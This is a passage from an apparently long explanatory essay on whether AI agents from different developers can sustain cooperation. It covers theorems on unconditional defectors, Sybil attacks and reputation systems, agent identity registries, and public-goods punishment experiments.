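If each agent is an unconditional defector independently of the others, Δ equals the probability of the most likely number of defectors among the other agents. If the expected number of defectors is *n*, this probability is roughly 1/√(2π*n*), unless *n* is very small. The table shows the results when 1 per cent of agents are unconditional defectors.

| Agents | Expected unconditional defectors | Δ | Most of the gains that can survive |
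|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | no limit |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.040 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0040 | 1.6% |

These are upper limits, so the best equilibrium may be much worse. When unconditional defectors make up 1 per cent of the population, about 98 per cent of random pairs contain two rational agents, so nearly all the loss comes from rational agents defecting against each other rather than from the direct harm the unconditional defectors do.

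A hundredfold increase in population cuts the limit only to a tenth. With fewer than about 250 agents it rules nothing out, so firms at a single dock have little reason to worry about the theorem, but it matters a great deal for a marketplace with a hundred thousand anonymous agents. The limit also depends on how the number of defectors grows with the population. If a population of any size contained one defector on average, Δ would stay near 0.37, and the bound would never limit cooperation with these payoffs.

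Adding well-behaved agents doesn't change much. Sugaya and Wolitzky allow some agents to be committed to other strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the partner's last move. This adds at most *bz* to the bound, where *z* now includes all committed agents. With the dock's payoffs, each further 1 per cent of committed agents can add about 1 per cent of the possible gains. A developer that trains its agents to be considerate adds their cooperation to the total, but cannot count on them to make the rational agents cooperate.

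The same reasoning can protect outsiders from a cartel. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, firms sell an identical product and would all profit by restricting output. Some of them don't know that the others are trying to collude, so they produce what would be best for them without a cartel. As the number of firms grows, total industry profit falls to zero in every equilibrium.

### When agents can single out a defector

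Anonymity is a strong assumption, since two companies' agents usually know whose agent they are dealing with. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that the theorem still holds for agents that can recognise one another and reward or punish each one separately, if the defectors' action is "population dominant". This means that an agent taking the action always gets more than the population average, by an amount proportional to the share of agents doing something else.

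Recognition therefore removes the problem in some situations but not in others.

| Situation | Can the others push a defector below the average? | Cooperation in a large population |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with partners who recognise each other | Yes | Possible |
| Public good with voluntary payments to contributors | No | Impossible |
| Public good with involuntary fines | Yes | Possible |
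| Help that also greatly benefits everyone else | No | Impossible |

"Possible" means that agents can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough and see everything that happens. In the first case, the others defect against the defector and cooperate among themselves. At the dock, the cooperators each get close to 2 per round, while the defector gets 1. This gives a rational agent a reason to distinguish itself from the defectors, whereas in the anonymous game it did better by copying them.

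Voluntary payments do not solve the problem, even if agents pay only those who contribute, because the money has to come from other agents. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, an agent can work, which lowers its own payoff but benefits everyone else, and it can send money to any other agent, with one cent of each dollar lost in transfer. A free rider that neither works nor pays still benefits from the others' work. Payments among the others only redistribute money and lose a little of it, so they cannot raise the others' average payoff above the free rider's.

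A fine takes money from the free rider itself, which can push its payoff below the average. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that the population can then provide a public good again. But among agents from separate companies, nobody has the power to collect the fine.

In the last case, helping a partner also benefits everyone else. Suppose that agents report faults in a shared map to their partners, and that each correction eventually reaches everyone. Helping costs the helper *C*, benefits its partner by *B* and benefits every other agent by *X*. The dock's payoffs correspond to *C* = 1, *B* = 2 and *X* = 0. Keep the same *C* and *B* but let *X* be positive. If the others help one another and refuse to help a defector, each helper gains *B* − *C* = 1 from the exchange with its partner. But the defector collects *X* from every helper, while each helper collects it only from the helpers outside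 its own pair, who number two fewer. The defector therefore falls behind only if 2*X* is less than 1. In general, cooperation is possible if *X* is below (*B* − *C*)/2 and impossible in a large population if *X* is above it.

In all four cases, the outcome depends on whether the others can punish a defector without punishing themselves as severely. If they can't, unconditional defectors do better than average, and rational agents join them. If they can, rational agents can distinguish themselves from the defectors. In the equilibria that Sugaya and Wolitzky construct, they do this in the first round by taking an action that an unconditional defector never takes, so everyone knows from then on which agents are worth cooperating with.

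### Reliable payers and voluntary members

A variant of the public goods example separates the agents who work from those who pay them. If each payer independently has a small chance of being a type that never pays, then in a large population the payers almost never pay and the workers almost never work. But if everyone knows that the payers are rational, there is an equilibrium in which rational workers always work and get paid only if they do. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that a single payer with enough money has the same effect. Such a payer does part of an authority's job without the power to fine anybody, because workers can be certain that it isn't a defector.

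A body that relies on voluntary contributions has more difficulty. Suppose it asks each agent how much it values a public good, decides whether to provide the good, and charges those who say they want it. Any agent may refuse to pay more than the good is worth to it. In a large population, one agent's answer hardly affects the decision, so an agent that wants the good can claim not to and receive it anyway. Mailath and Postlewaite proved in 1990 that as the population grows, the payment the body can extract from each agent shrinks to zero, so it almost never provides a good whose cost per agent stays constant. Sugaya and Wolitzky derive a version of this result from the same lemma as the theorem about defectors. The result holds even without unconditional defectors, but it depends on the agents' right to opt out, which a central authority by definition does not give them.

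### Partners who rarely meet again

The first case in the table assumed that agents see everything. An agent might instead recognise its partners but see only what they do to it. If it expects to meet each partner many times, it can treat every partnership as a separate repeated game, and a few unconditional defectors do little harm. In a large population, however, it may not meet most partners twice. With 100,000 agents and δ = 0.999, an agent expects to play about a thousand rounds, so it has only about a 1 per cent chance of meeting a given partner again.

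*Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) showed that cooperation disappears under these conditions if agents communicate only through their actions. A victim is unlikely to meet the defector again, so third parties have to punish the defector, and they need to know which agent it is. But an agent can convey only one bit of information per round by cooperating or defecting. Keeping track of *N* agents requires a number of bits proportional to *N*, and therefore a similar number of rounds. Punishment would come too late to deter anybody.

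Letting partners talk before they act makes cooperation possible again. In the simplest scheme, each agent keeps a blacklist of those it believes have defected against a rational agent, shares the list with every partner, and defects against anyone on it. Agents that pass on what they hear can inform the whole population in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of *N*. If the number of agents who know about a defection doubles each round, all 100,000 agents in a population would know in about 17 rounds.

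Blacklists aren't quite an equilibrium. The scheme would break down if a large share of the population were unconditional defectors, and even a remote possibility of this can unravel it. Sugaya and Wolitzky fix the problem with a more complicated scheme in which agents cooperate only once they have learned from others that enough of the population is rational.

The scheme also needs messages long enough to carry a separate verdict on each member of a sizeable fraction of the population. This would be impractical for people, but a yes-or-no verdict on each of 100,000 agents fits into 12,500 bytes. Software agents could exchange such lists at every meeting if their developers agreed on a format and on what counts as a defection.

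In Heller and Mohlin's model, agents see a sample of each partner's past actions and can cooperate without communicating. Where cooperation is stable, it survives any mixture of committed strategies as long as the share of committed agents is close to zero. This is compatible with the theorem about anonymous agents, since the sample lets agents direct their punishment at one partner.

Agents that have neither records nor a way to communicate could limit the harm from defectors by splitting into smaller groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) suggest this in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, though it means giving up some gains from trade. If 1 per cent of agents are unconditional defectors, about nine in ten groups of ten contain none. A haulier's agent in such a group would be safer, but it could no longer accept a better offer from outside.

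Small groups also cope better when dealings sometimes fail even though both partners cooperated. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) calculate how often a large community can tolerate such failures if others see only whether each dealing succeeded. They consider equilibria in which partners never settle for an outcome if they could sustain another that is better for both. With the dock's payoffs, their formula rules out cooperation if there is any chance of an accidental failure. If agents gained only half as much by defecting against a cooperator, the community could tolerate accidental failures in at most one dealing in nine.

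### Defectors from the same developer

The proof for anonymous agents depends on a copycat being hard to notice. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention an exception, which they call "rather artificial". If everyone knows that the number of unconditional defectors is even, a single copycat makes the count odd and so reveals that there is a copycat. AI agents might come close to this case. Suppose that a hundred developers each supply ten identical agents, and that a developer's agents are either all unconditional defectors or all rational. The number of real defectors is then always a multiple of ten. The population can threaten to stop cooperating whenever it counts any other number, and real defectors alone will never trigger the threat.

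If agents know who built whom, they can spot a copycat more directly, because the other nine agents from the same builder are still cooperating. The 2023 version of the theorem assumes that no agent's type is especially closely tied to the types of particular other agents. Sugaya and Wolitzky say the result would typically fail without this assumption, for this same reason.

There is slight evidence that AI agents' behaviour clusters in this way. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares language models with a mathematical model of evolution, which predicts more unconditional defection as the stakes rise. Taken together, the language models showed less, but this was mainly because of the GPT and Grok models, and trends varied between individual models. Differences between models do not prove that copies of one model behave alike, particularly when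 their owners give them different instructions.

Clustering also has to be nearly complete to make copycats visible. Suppose that, besides the clusters, one agent in a thousand becomes an unconditional defector on its own because of a faulty update or a careless instruction. In a population of 100,000, that is about a hundred agents. A copycat then looks like one more faulty agent, and the distribution is smooth again. At most about 16 per cent of the gains from cooperation can survive among anonymous agents in this case.

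The number of players depends on who decides whether an agent defects. If each developer fixes the behaviour of all its agents, the players are the developers. A hundred players, each with a 1 per cent chance of being an unconditional defector, are too few for the bound to limit cooperation. But if every customer can tell its own agent to hoard slots, there are as many players as customers, which is enough for the bound to limit cooperation. Developers that prevent customers from giving such instructions would make cooperation easier to enforce, even if they agreed on nothing else.

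Experiments with a handful of agents cannot settle these questions. *SODE* (2026) resembles the theorem's setting in that its societies of five language-model agents never learn their partners' identities. But all five agents run on the same model with different instructions, and with 1 per cent of agents defecting unconditionally, the bound rules nothing out in a group that small. Each pair also plays ten rounds in a row, so an agent can punish its current partner without knowing who it is.

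### Screening and exclusion

Testing agents before they join helps less than one might expect, because the bound depends on how many unconditional defectors remain. In a population of 100,000 anonymous agents, of which 1 per cent are unconditional defectors, a test that catches 90 per cent of the defectors leaves about a hundred and raises the limit on surviving gains from 5 to 16 per cent. Catching 99 per cent leaves ten and raises the limit to 50 per cent. The limit disappears only when fewer than three are expected to remain in the whole population. Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed, because rational agents may still defect for the reasons in the previous section, and a test for unconditional defection will not catch them.

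Exclusion after the fact is more promising because it harms only the defector. How well it works depends on what the others can exclude the defector from. A faster queue at the dock benefits everyone who uses it, including agents that hoard slots, but the others may be able to refuse a hoarder something else. Suppose agents also trade in pairs, and those who recognise a hoarder defect against it there. The hoarder then loses 1 unit each round, which is the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If an agent gives up less than 1 unit per round by restraining its bookings, the hoarder ends up below the average, and its action is no longer population dominant.

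Agents could therefore use their private dealings to protect a common good, even if no one has the power to impose fines. In a prisoner's dilemma, they lose nothing by refusing to cooperate with the hoarder. They need to keep the blacklist themselves, because Pei's result shows the danger of letting agents erase their own bad entries. A hoarder that can return under a new name also escapes the blacklist.

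## Telling agents apart when nobody issues identities

In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang use the term "whitewashing" for an agent that has cheated taking a new name to escape its record.

One party can also pose as many by running agents under different names at once, which is called a Sybil attack. A thousand copies can fill their records by cooperating with one another, so a partner who samples their past finds nothing wrong. They can also all accuse the same honest agent of cheating. If the dock allows each agent one reserve slot, together they can hold a thousand slots.

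Cryptography solves only part of the problem of telling agents apart. An agent can generate a pair of keys, publish one as its name and sign messages with the other. Nobody else can then sign under that name. But the agent can generate a million such pairs, so a signature doesn't show that two names belong to different parties.

### Why agents can't establish this among themselves

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether participants in a network could tell which names belong to different parties. He assumed favorable conditions, in which every message reaches every honest participant within a fixed time and nobody can break the cryptography. Without a trusted agency, a participant can either test a name directly or rely on names it has already accepted to vouch for it.

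The only direct test is to demand something that one party couldn't do alone. The tester might send each name a different puzzle that takes a lot of computation, or a large block of data to store. Douceur showed in four steps how such tests fail.

1. **Unequal resources.** The weakest honest agent has to be able to pass. A party with *ρ* times that agent's resources can therefore pass as *ρ* agents. If the haulier's agent runs on a small device in a lorry, a party with a thousand times its computing power can pass as a thousand agents.
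2. **Tests at different times.** A party that has solved one puzzle can use the same computer for the next, so it can acquire names without limit unless the tester examines them all at once. With storage, the tester can keep asking for excerpts of the data, but then honest agents have to give up most of their storage to the test.
3. **Vouching.** Suppose an agent accepts any name that *q* accepted names vouch for. Once attackers have *q* accepted names, they can vouch for as many more as they like.
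4. **Uncoordinated testers.** Even the weakest attacker can present one name to *q* honest agents, and later a different name to another *q*. With 1,000 honest agents and *q* = 10, it gets 100 names accepted.

Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks remain possible without a logically centralised authority, except under unrealistic conditions. All participants would need nearly equal resources and would have to test all names simultaneously. If a name were accepted on others' word, the number vouching for it would have to exceed the number of faulty participants in the whole system. Agents from different developers are unlikely to meet even the first condition, nearly equal resources.

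The argument concerns strangers on a network, so it matters little to a few firms that have signed a lease together. It also doesn't show whether an attack would be worthwhile. If all identities are tested at the same time, an attacker needs a thousand times the resources to maintain a thousand identities as to maintain one, which may be more than the attack would gain.

Some systems that seem to do without an identity issuer rely on one indirectly. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses and so relied on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates those addresses. He warned that a change to how addresses work, made for unrelated reasons, could undermine such a system's security.

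### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

Agents that can't stop others from changing names can still make it unprofitable. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are the dock's with 1 subtracted from each, so their results apply directly. Agents are paired at random in each round. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but any agent can freely take a new name between rounds.

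If names were permanent, agents could cooperate with newcomers and punish only agents that had just cheated. But an agent that can change its name at will could cheat and return as a newcomer every time, much as agents in Wolitzky's model could leave for a new partner. Threatening to stop all cooperation after any defection would deter this, but that threat is as fragile as contagion.

Friedman and Resnick's solution makes newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established agent, the newcomer cooperates and the established agent defects, so the newcomer gets 0 instead of 2. Suppose δ, the probability of another round, is 0.9. An established agent that cheats gains 1 now, but if there is another round, it returns as a newcomer and loses 2. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than it gains by cheating.

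This calculation ignores meetings between two newcomers. Friedman and Resnick include those meetings, and also let established agents defect only as often as necessary. In a large population where mistakes are rare, agents then lose 1/(2*T* − 1) of the gains from cooperation, where *T* is the average number of rounds an agent plays.

| Average rounds per agent | How often established agents must defect against newcomers | Gains from cooperation lost |
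|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 14% |
| 10 | 58% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 51% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.05% |

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does substantially better than one in which newcomers pay dues, when the population is large and agents occasionally make mistakes. Established agents must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again under a new identity. Dues create this difference with little total loss because the newcomer cooperates while the established agent defects, so the newcomer loses 2 units but the established agent gains 1. If two new partners instead begin by defecting against each other, as in Wolitzky's model of partnerships, neither gains what the other loses.

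The loss is negligible for an agent that will trade for years. But an honest agent that its owner started for a single purchase takes that loss in the only round it plays.

More rounds of dues are needed when some agents gain more from cheating than others. An agent that would get 5 by cheating a cooperator gains 3 over cooperating. One round of dues has an expected loss of only 1.8, so deterring this agent takes two rounds, with an expected loss of 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42. Since nobody can tell which newcomers would gain more by cheating, every newcomer has to go through two rounds.

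### Fees, computation and stakes

An entry fee could replace dues and let agents trust newcomers immediately. But it proves only that somebody paid for the name, so it would screen newcomers by their ability to pay rather than their honesty.

Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with principals of different wealth. Suppose agents last ten rounds on average, and a fee of *F* is a loss of *F* units to a poor principal but only *F*/100 to a wealthy one. Cheating once gains 1 unit but brings a second fee if the agent survives to the next round, which has a probability of 0.9. Deterring the wealthy principal therefore requires 0.9 × *F*/100 ≥ 1, or a fee of at least 111. The poor principal won't pay more than 10, because a lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10 units more than mutual defection.

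Computational puzzles have the same weakness, since they are easiest for whoever has the most computers. They also waste the computing resources used to solve them, whereas a fee goes to somebody.

A stake is a deposit that an agent loses, in whole or in part, if it cheats. Honest agents eventually get theirs back, so it costs them less than a fee of the same size. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires the part that can be confiscated to be at least as large as the most an agent could gain from one attack. If that gain is 100 and half the deposit can be confiscated, the deposit must be at least 200. The agent also mustn't be able to use one deposit to back several attacks at once.

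But someone has to decide that an agent cheated before its deposit can be taken, which is why Friedman and Resnick preferred fees to deposits. A program can confiscate a deposit automatically if it can check the evidence, such as two contradictory statements signed with the same key. But when a slot goes unused, the program cannot tell whether the agent cheated or its lorry broke down.

### Vouching with limited liability

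Douceur's third step assumes that anyone holding an accepted name can vouch for any number of other names. This assumption no longer holds if each agent limits how much it is prepared to lose by trusting another.

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, propose a payment system that works this way. Each link in a network has a capacity, which is the amount of trust one agent extends to another. A client can pay a provider only if the links on one or more routes between them have enough free capacity. The payment reserves that capacity. Positive or neutral feedback from the client then frees it, while negative feedback uses it up permanently.

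Suppose a fraudster runs a thousand fake providers, and honest agents have extended only two links to the whole group, each with a capacity of $10. Every payment from an honest client to a fake provider must cross one of those links, so honest clients can have at most $20 at risk at any time, however many fakes there are and however highly they rate one another. In Zhang, Luo and Kate's tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit.

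The fraudster could instead pose as a client and leave unjustified negative feedback to use up honest agents' capacity. It must first pay honest providers and rate those payments positively, because only such payments give it a route into the honest part of the network. If routes have at most four links, it can destroy at most three dollars of capacity for each dollar it has paid.

The system limits what a party can take across all its names, but it doesn't reveal which names belong to the same party. Honest agents collectively exclude strangers by extending no capacity to them, and the system fails if honest agents extend too much. It also needs a starting set of agents that everyone assumes are honest. New providers get their first link by paying a fee to one of these agents, so the people who choose the starting set have considerable influence over who can trade.

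### Trust scores that spread through a network

EigenTrust turns many local opinions into one score for each participant. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it to reduce downloads of fake files in file-sharing networks. It gives more weight to the ratings of participants who themselves have high scores. In each round of the calculation,

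new score of *i* = (1 − *a*) × (the sum over all *j* of *c*ⱼᵢ × score of *j*) + *a* × *p*ᵢ.

Here *c*ⱼᵢ is the share of *j*'s approval that goes to *i*, *p*ᵢ is *i*'s share of some starting trust, and *a* is the weight of that starting trust. The calculation repeats until the scores settle.

Suppose a ring of fake agents approve only of one another, while honest agents mistakenly give the ring 1 per cent of their approval. If *a* is 0.1 and all the starting trust goes to honest agents, the ring ends up with about 8 per cent of the total score. Adding more fakes doesn't increase its share. But if the starting trust is spread equally over all names and nine in ten names are fake, the ring gets 91 per cent.

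Simulations by Zhang, Ma and colleagues support the same conclusion. In a network with a malicious group, attacks succeeded 14 per cent of the time when agents chose providers at random. EigenTrust with a trusted starting set cut this to 4 per cent, but with equal starting trust for all agents it raised the rate to 23 per cent, worse than random choice. A score therefore measures how well connected an agent is to the starting set, and whoever chooses that set decides whose approval counts.

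An agent can also earn trust in one kind of work and abuse it in another. Zhang, Ma and colleagues simulated 100 agents doing five kinds of work. Attackers built up good scores by writing code, then gave bad service in security reviews. With a single EigenTrust score for all work, attacks succeeded 38 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent with random choice. Their variant, MG-EigenTrust, keeps a score for each kind of work, limits how far trust carries over and confiscates the stakes of proven cheats. It reduced the attack success rate to 3 per cent.

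Nearly all of this improvement came from confiscation. Without it, attacks succeeded 33 per cent of the time. The simulation supplied the proof of cheating, but getting that proof is the hard part in practice. The system flagged 95 per cent of attackers but also 55 per cent of honest agents, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues say it isn't ready for deployment.

If those rates applied to every round at the dock, the condition derived earlier, (*p* − *q*) × *s* > 1, would require a sanction of about 2.5. An honest agent would then lose an average of 1.4 per round to mistaken sanctions, more than it gains from cooperation.

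### Agent registries on public blockchains

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain under common rules. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent and get a lasting ID number for it, and clients can post ratings under that number. An agent can't delete a bad rating, which avoids the problem in Pei's model.

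Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
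| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Registrations had passed 550,000 by October, according to Zhang, Luo and Kate, but such counts are a poor guide to how many agents are working. Most registrations were placeholders, and on Ethereum the top 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of the agents.

The ratings are hardly more informative. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but owners can get around this by using another address. Zhang, Luo and Kate point out that over 98 per cent of the ratings in Xiong and colleagues' data had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. One top rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent above a score of 90. An agent that gains $10 by cheating could pay for about 180 ratings on Ethereum.

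The test flags reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source. Unrelated people might share a source, so a flag doesn't prove that a reviewer is fake. But the price of a rating doesn't depend on this test, and at a fraction of a cent to a few cents, it is too low to deter anyone.

Agents' numbers are also transferable, so a cheat can buy a number with a good record instead of earning that record. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but these were not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

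### What counts as the same agent

Even an honest registry needs a rule for what a name refers to. Unlike a person, a software agent can run as several copies, and editing a paragraph of its instructions can change its character. The effect of sanctioning a name therefore depends on what that name refers to.

| The name stands for | Who bears a sanction | How a cheat escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Every customer using the model | Switching models |
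| A running instance | One agent with its own memory and tools | Starting a new instance |
| The code and settings | Every copy with the same settings | Changing a line of the instructions |
| The developer | All the developer's customers | Changing developers |
| The principal | Whoever the agent acts for | Getting another legal identity |

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose an identifier for each instance of an agent, meaning one user's copy with its own history, memory and tools. They argue that instances of the same model may deserve different treatment because they can have different users and behave differently. The identifier would link to certificates covering, for example, which tools the instance can use and how much it may do without approval.

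Telling agents apart helps a partner predict what an agent will do, but it does little to deter cheating. An owner loses almost nothing when an instance is shut down, so a sanction usually has to reach the principal or the developer.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues try to serve both purposes with an identifier computed from the agent's program, its settings and its user's verified identity. The settings can include the model and the instruction template. Each update adds a signed entry to a chain, so the agent keeps its history when it changes. Partners can see that a well-behaved agent received new instructions yesterday, but they still have to judge whether its old record still applies. Two copies with identical settings may also behave differently because they receive different inputs.

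An agent can prove that it is running the registered version, but producing the proof is slow. In tests, it took at least 39 seconds, and about three minutes for larger amounts of data, though others could check the proof in less than a tenth of a second. Zhang, Ma and colleagues therefore reserve the strongest proofs for disputes.

### Tying agents to accountable principals

Chan and colleagues compare linking an agent to a legally responsible person or company with putting a number plate on a car. The link needn't be public, because a trusted third party could hold the name and release it only when somebody has a legal claim. The link lets a victim pursue that person or company after the agent has gone, and lets others exclude all of their agents together.

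Linking an agent to its principal fails if the principal uses a stolen identity or lives where the victim can't enforce a claim. A company that can set up subsidiaries cheaply can use each one as a new pseudonym. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice a certifier has to check by hand or in person that nobody gets two certificates, which is expensive in a large system.

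Chan and colleagues found no general system for authenticating agents to one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) still lists standards for agent identity among the gaps. Partial systems include signed identification for web crawlers, payment networks' checks on agents, and national identity standards.

All of these need an issuer, but an issuer needn't have the other powers of a central authority. Friedman and Resnick describe an issuer that gives each principal a single certificate for each area of activity, such as a marketplace. The principal chooses a pseudonym, encrypts it, and sends it to the issuer signed with its real identity. The issuer checks that this principal has no certificate yet and signs the pseudonym without being able to read it. Other agents know that the holder can't come back under a second certified name, though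 neither they nor the issuer can tell who the holder is.

Newcomers with a certificate no longer have to accept worse treatment at first, and their partners can treat uncertified names with suspicion. The issuer doesn't watch anyone's conduct or punish anyone. It could still shut a principal out by refusing it a certificate, and the principal couldn't go to a competitor. Competing issuers would have to share their lists of certificate holders to stop a principal from collecting a certificate from each. Friedman and Resnick therefore suggest auctioning the monopoly and auditing whoever wins it.

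## Punishment by peers

Agents that can recognise a defector can try to punish it. In a public goods game, an agent that responds to defection by withholding its own contribution also hurts the cooperators, so agents need a sanction that can single out the defector. In a large population, such a sanction can determine whether cooperation is possible at all.

Many experiments on such sanctions use roughly the same numbers. Four players each get 20 tokens per round, and every token in the common pot returns 0.4 to each of the four. A player that withholds a token keeps 1 and gives up 0.4, so it gains 0.6, or 12 if it withholds all 20. Once everyone's contributions are known, any player can pay 1 token to remove 3 from another, so the others can cancel a gain of 12 by paying 4 in total.

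When a player withholds 20 tokens, the group loses 12, because the pot would have turned the 20 into 32. Punishing that player destroys another 16, since the punishers give up only 4 tokens but the defector loses 12. The group comes out ahead only if the defector then contributes fully for at least two rounds in which it would otherwise have withheld everything. No tokens are lost if the threat of punishment is enough to keep players contributing.

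### Leaving the cost to others

A player that withholds everything costs each of the other three 8 tokens per round. Suppose one of them pays 4 to punish it, and the defector contributes fully in the next round. The punisher gains a net 4 tokens, while the two players that did nothing gain 8 each. An agent that cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing defectors to others is a second-order free rider. Each of the three would prefer somebody else to act, and if they all wait, the defector goes unpunished.

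In a group of four, an agent that expects nobody else to punish may still do best by punishing, since it spends 4 tokens and gets back 8 each round if the defector starts contributing. This reasoning fails in the last round, when the defector has no later contributions to make, and in large groups. If a hundred members share a pot that grows by the same factor of 1.6, each token contributed returns only 0.016 to each member. Cancelling the gain from withholding 20 tokens then costs 6.56 tokens, while a reformed defector's contributions return 0.32 per round to each of the others. A lone punisher would need 21 rounds to recover its costs.

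Agents could also punish those that fail to punish. In the group of four, an agent saves 4 tokens by not punishing, so the others have to take 4 from it to deter this, which costs them 1.33. Deterring an agent that doesn't help with that costs 0.44, and so on. Each step costs a third as much as the one before, and the total, including the first 4 tokens, is 6. A bigger obstacle than the expense is that agents need to know who should have punished whom and whether they did, which is harder to observe than a contribution.

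### Experiments with people

People punish defectors even when they cannot profit from it. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999; journal version 2000), 112 students played the game in groups of four. The contribution stage had the payoffs above. Each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round, and the cost to the punisher rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some in the same group throughout and others in groups that changed every round.

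Everyone knew which round was last. Players who cared only about money would not punish in that round and, by the same reasoning as for the tenth delivery, would not punish or contribute in any earlier round either. Average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens, were very different.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

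Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it went away, which suggests that the threat itself deterred defection. Players also carried out the threat, and in the fixed groups, those who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of their earnings to punishment.

The fixed groups did better because they could settle on a standard for punishment to enforce. Players in the changing groups met for a single round and had little opportunity to develop one. In the fixed groups' last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of players contributed everything. In the changing groups, contributions were scattered over the whole range, and only 14 per cent of players chose the most common amount.

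In a 2002 follow-up, Fehr and Gächter let players pay 1 unit to remove 3 from another player. A textbook summary, Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, describes the same contrast, in which contributions rose from trial to trial with punishment and fell without it.

Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at defectors. They draw on the idea that emotions make threats credible, because an angry person will carry out a threat that a calculating one would abandon. A software agent is willing to do this only if its training or instructions make it so. A developer that leaves out this willingness spares its customers what they would lose by punishing, and they still benefit when other developers' agents punish.

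The experimenters' software also did much of an authority's work. It gave each player one place in the group, reported every contribution correctly and took the tokens from anyone whom the others punished, so the players only had to decide whether to punish. No agent at the loading dock can collect a fine. The closest substitute is to refuse business that is worth more to the offender than to the punisher. A manufacturer that can choose among ten hauliers loses little by refusing to use one that depends on it, but that haulier can hardly punish the manufacturer at all.

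According to the review *Punishment*, most studies that link the option to punish with more cooperation also differ from ordinary life in preventing the targets from retaliating, for instance by changing the groups every round. The review cites a meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange covering 18 societies, in which punishment increased cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. There were signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

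### When people punish cooperators

People who can punish others won't necessarily punish defectors. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, players could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player, and nobody learned who had punished them.

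Students in different cities punished low contributors to a broadly similar degree. The cities differed much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, in which a player punishes someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. This was rare in Boston, but in some other cities students punished such players about as harshly as those who had contributed less than they had.

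When students could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 29 per cent of the endowment in the least cooperative group to 90 per cent in the most cooperative. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment. In some cities, the option to punish didn't increase cooperation.

Revenge explains part of this. Players who were punished in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next, perhaps because they suspected high contributors of having punished them. Antisocial punishment also makes punishing defectors less effective. A low contributor has less reason to give more if high contributors get punished too, and in cities with more antisocial punishment, each punishment point raised a low contributor's next contribution by less.

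Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. Peer punishment therefore seems to have worked best among people who grew up under effective central authorities, which is a reason to doubt that it can replace them. This evidence is only correlational, though. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports an experiment that varied the level of cooperation directly and found that more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. The paper's explanation for the opposite pattern across societies is that antisocial punishment may reduce cooperation, rather than result from low cooperation.

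Unreliable sanctions have a similar effect. In the online experiments of *The cost of noise*, chance partly determined the outcome of punishment. Players spent more on punishing, but more of the punishment fell on cooperators, and cooperation did not increase. Players therefore lost the tokens that punishment destroyed without gaining the returns that higher contributions would have brought.

Punishment may work better when it is obvious who is holding the group back. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. In the standard game, it undermined cooperation. In a version where the lowest contribution determined the outcome for the whole group, players punished less, contributed much more than they did without sanctions, and ended up better off. The standard game resembles a queue that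 gets a little longer with each spare booking, and the second version resembles a shared computing job that cannot finish until the slowest agent delivers its part.

### Choosing a group that punishes

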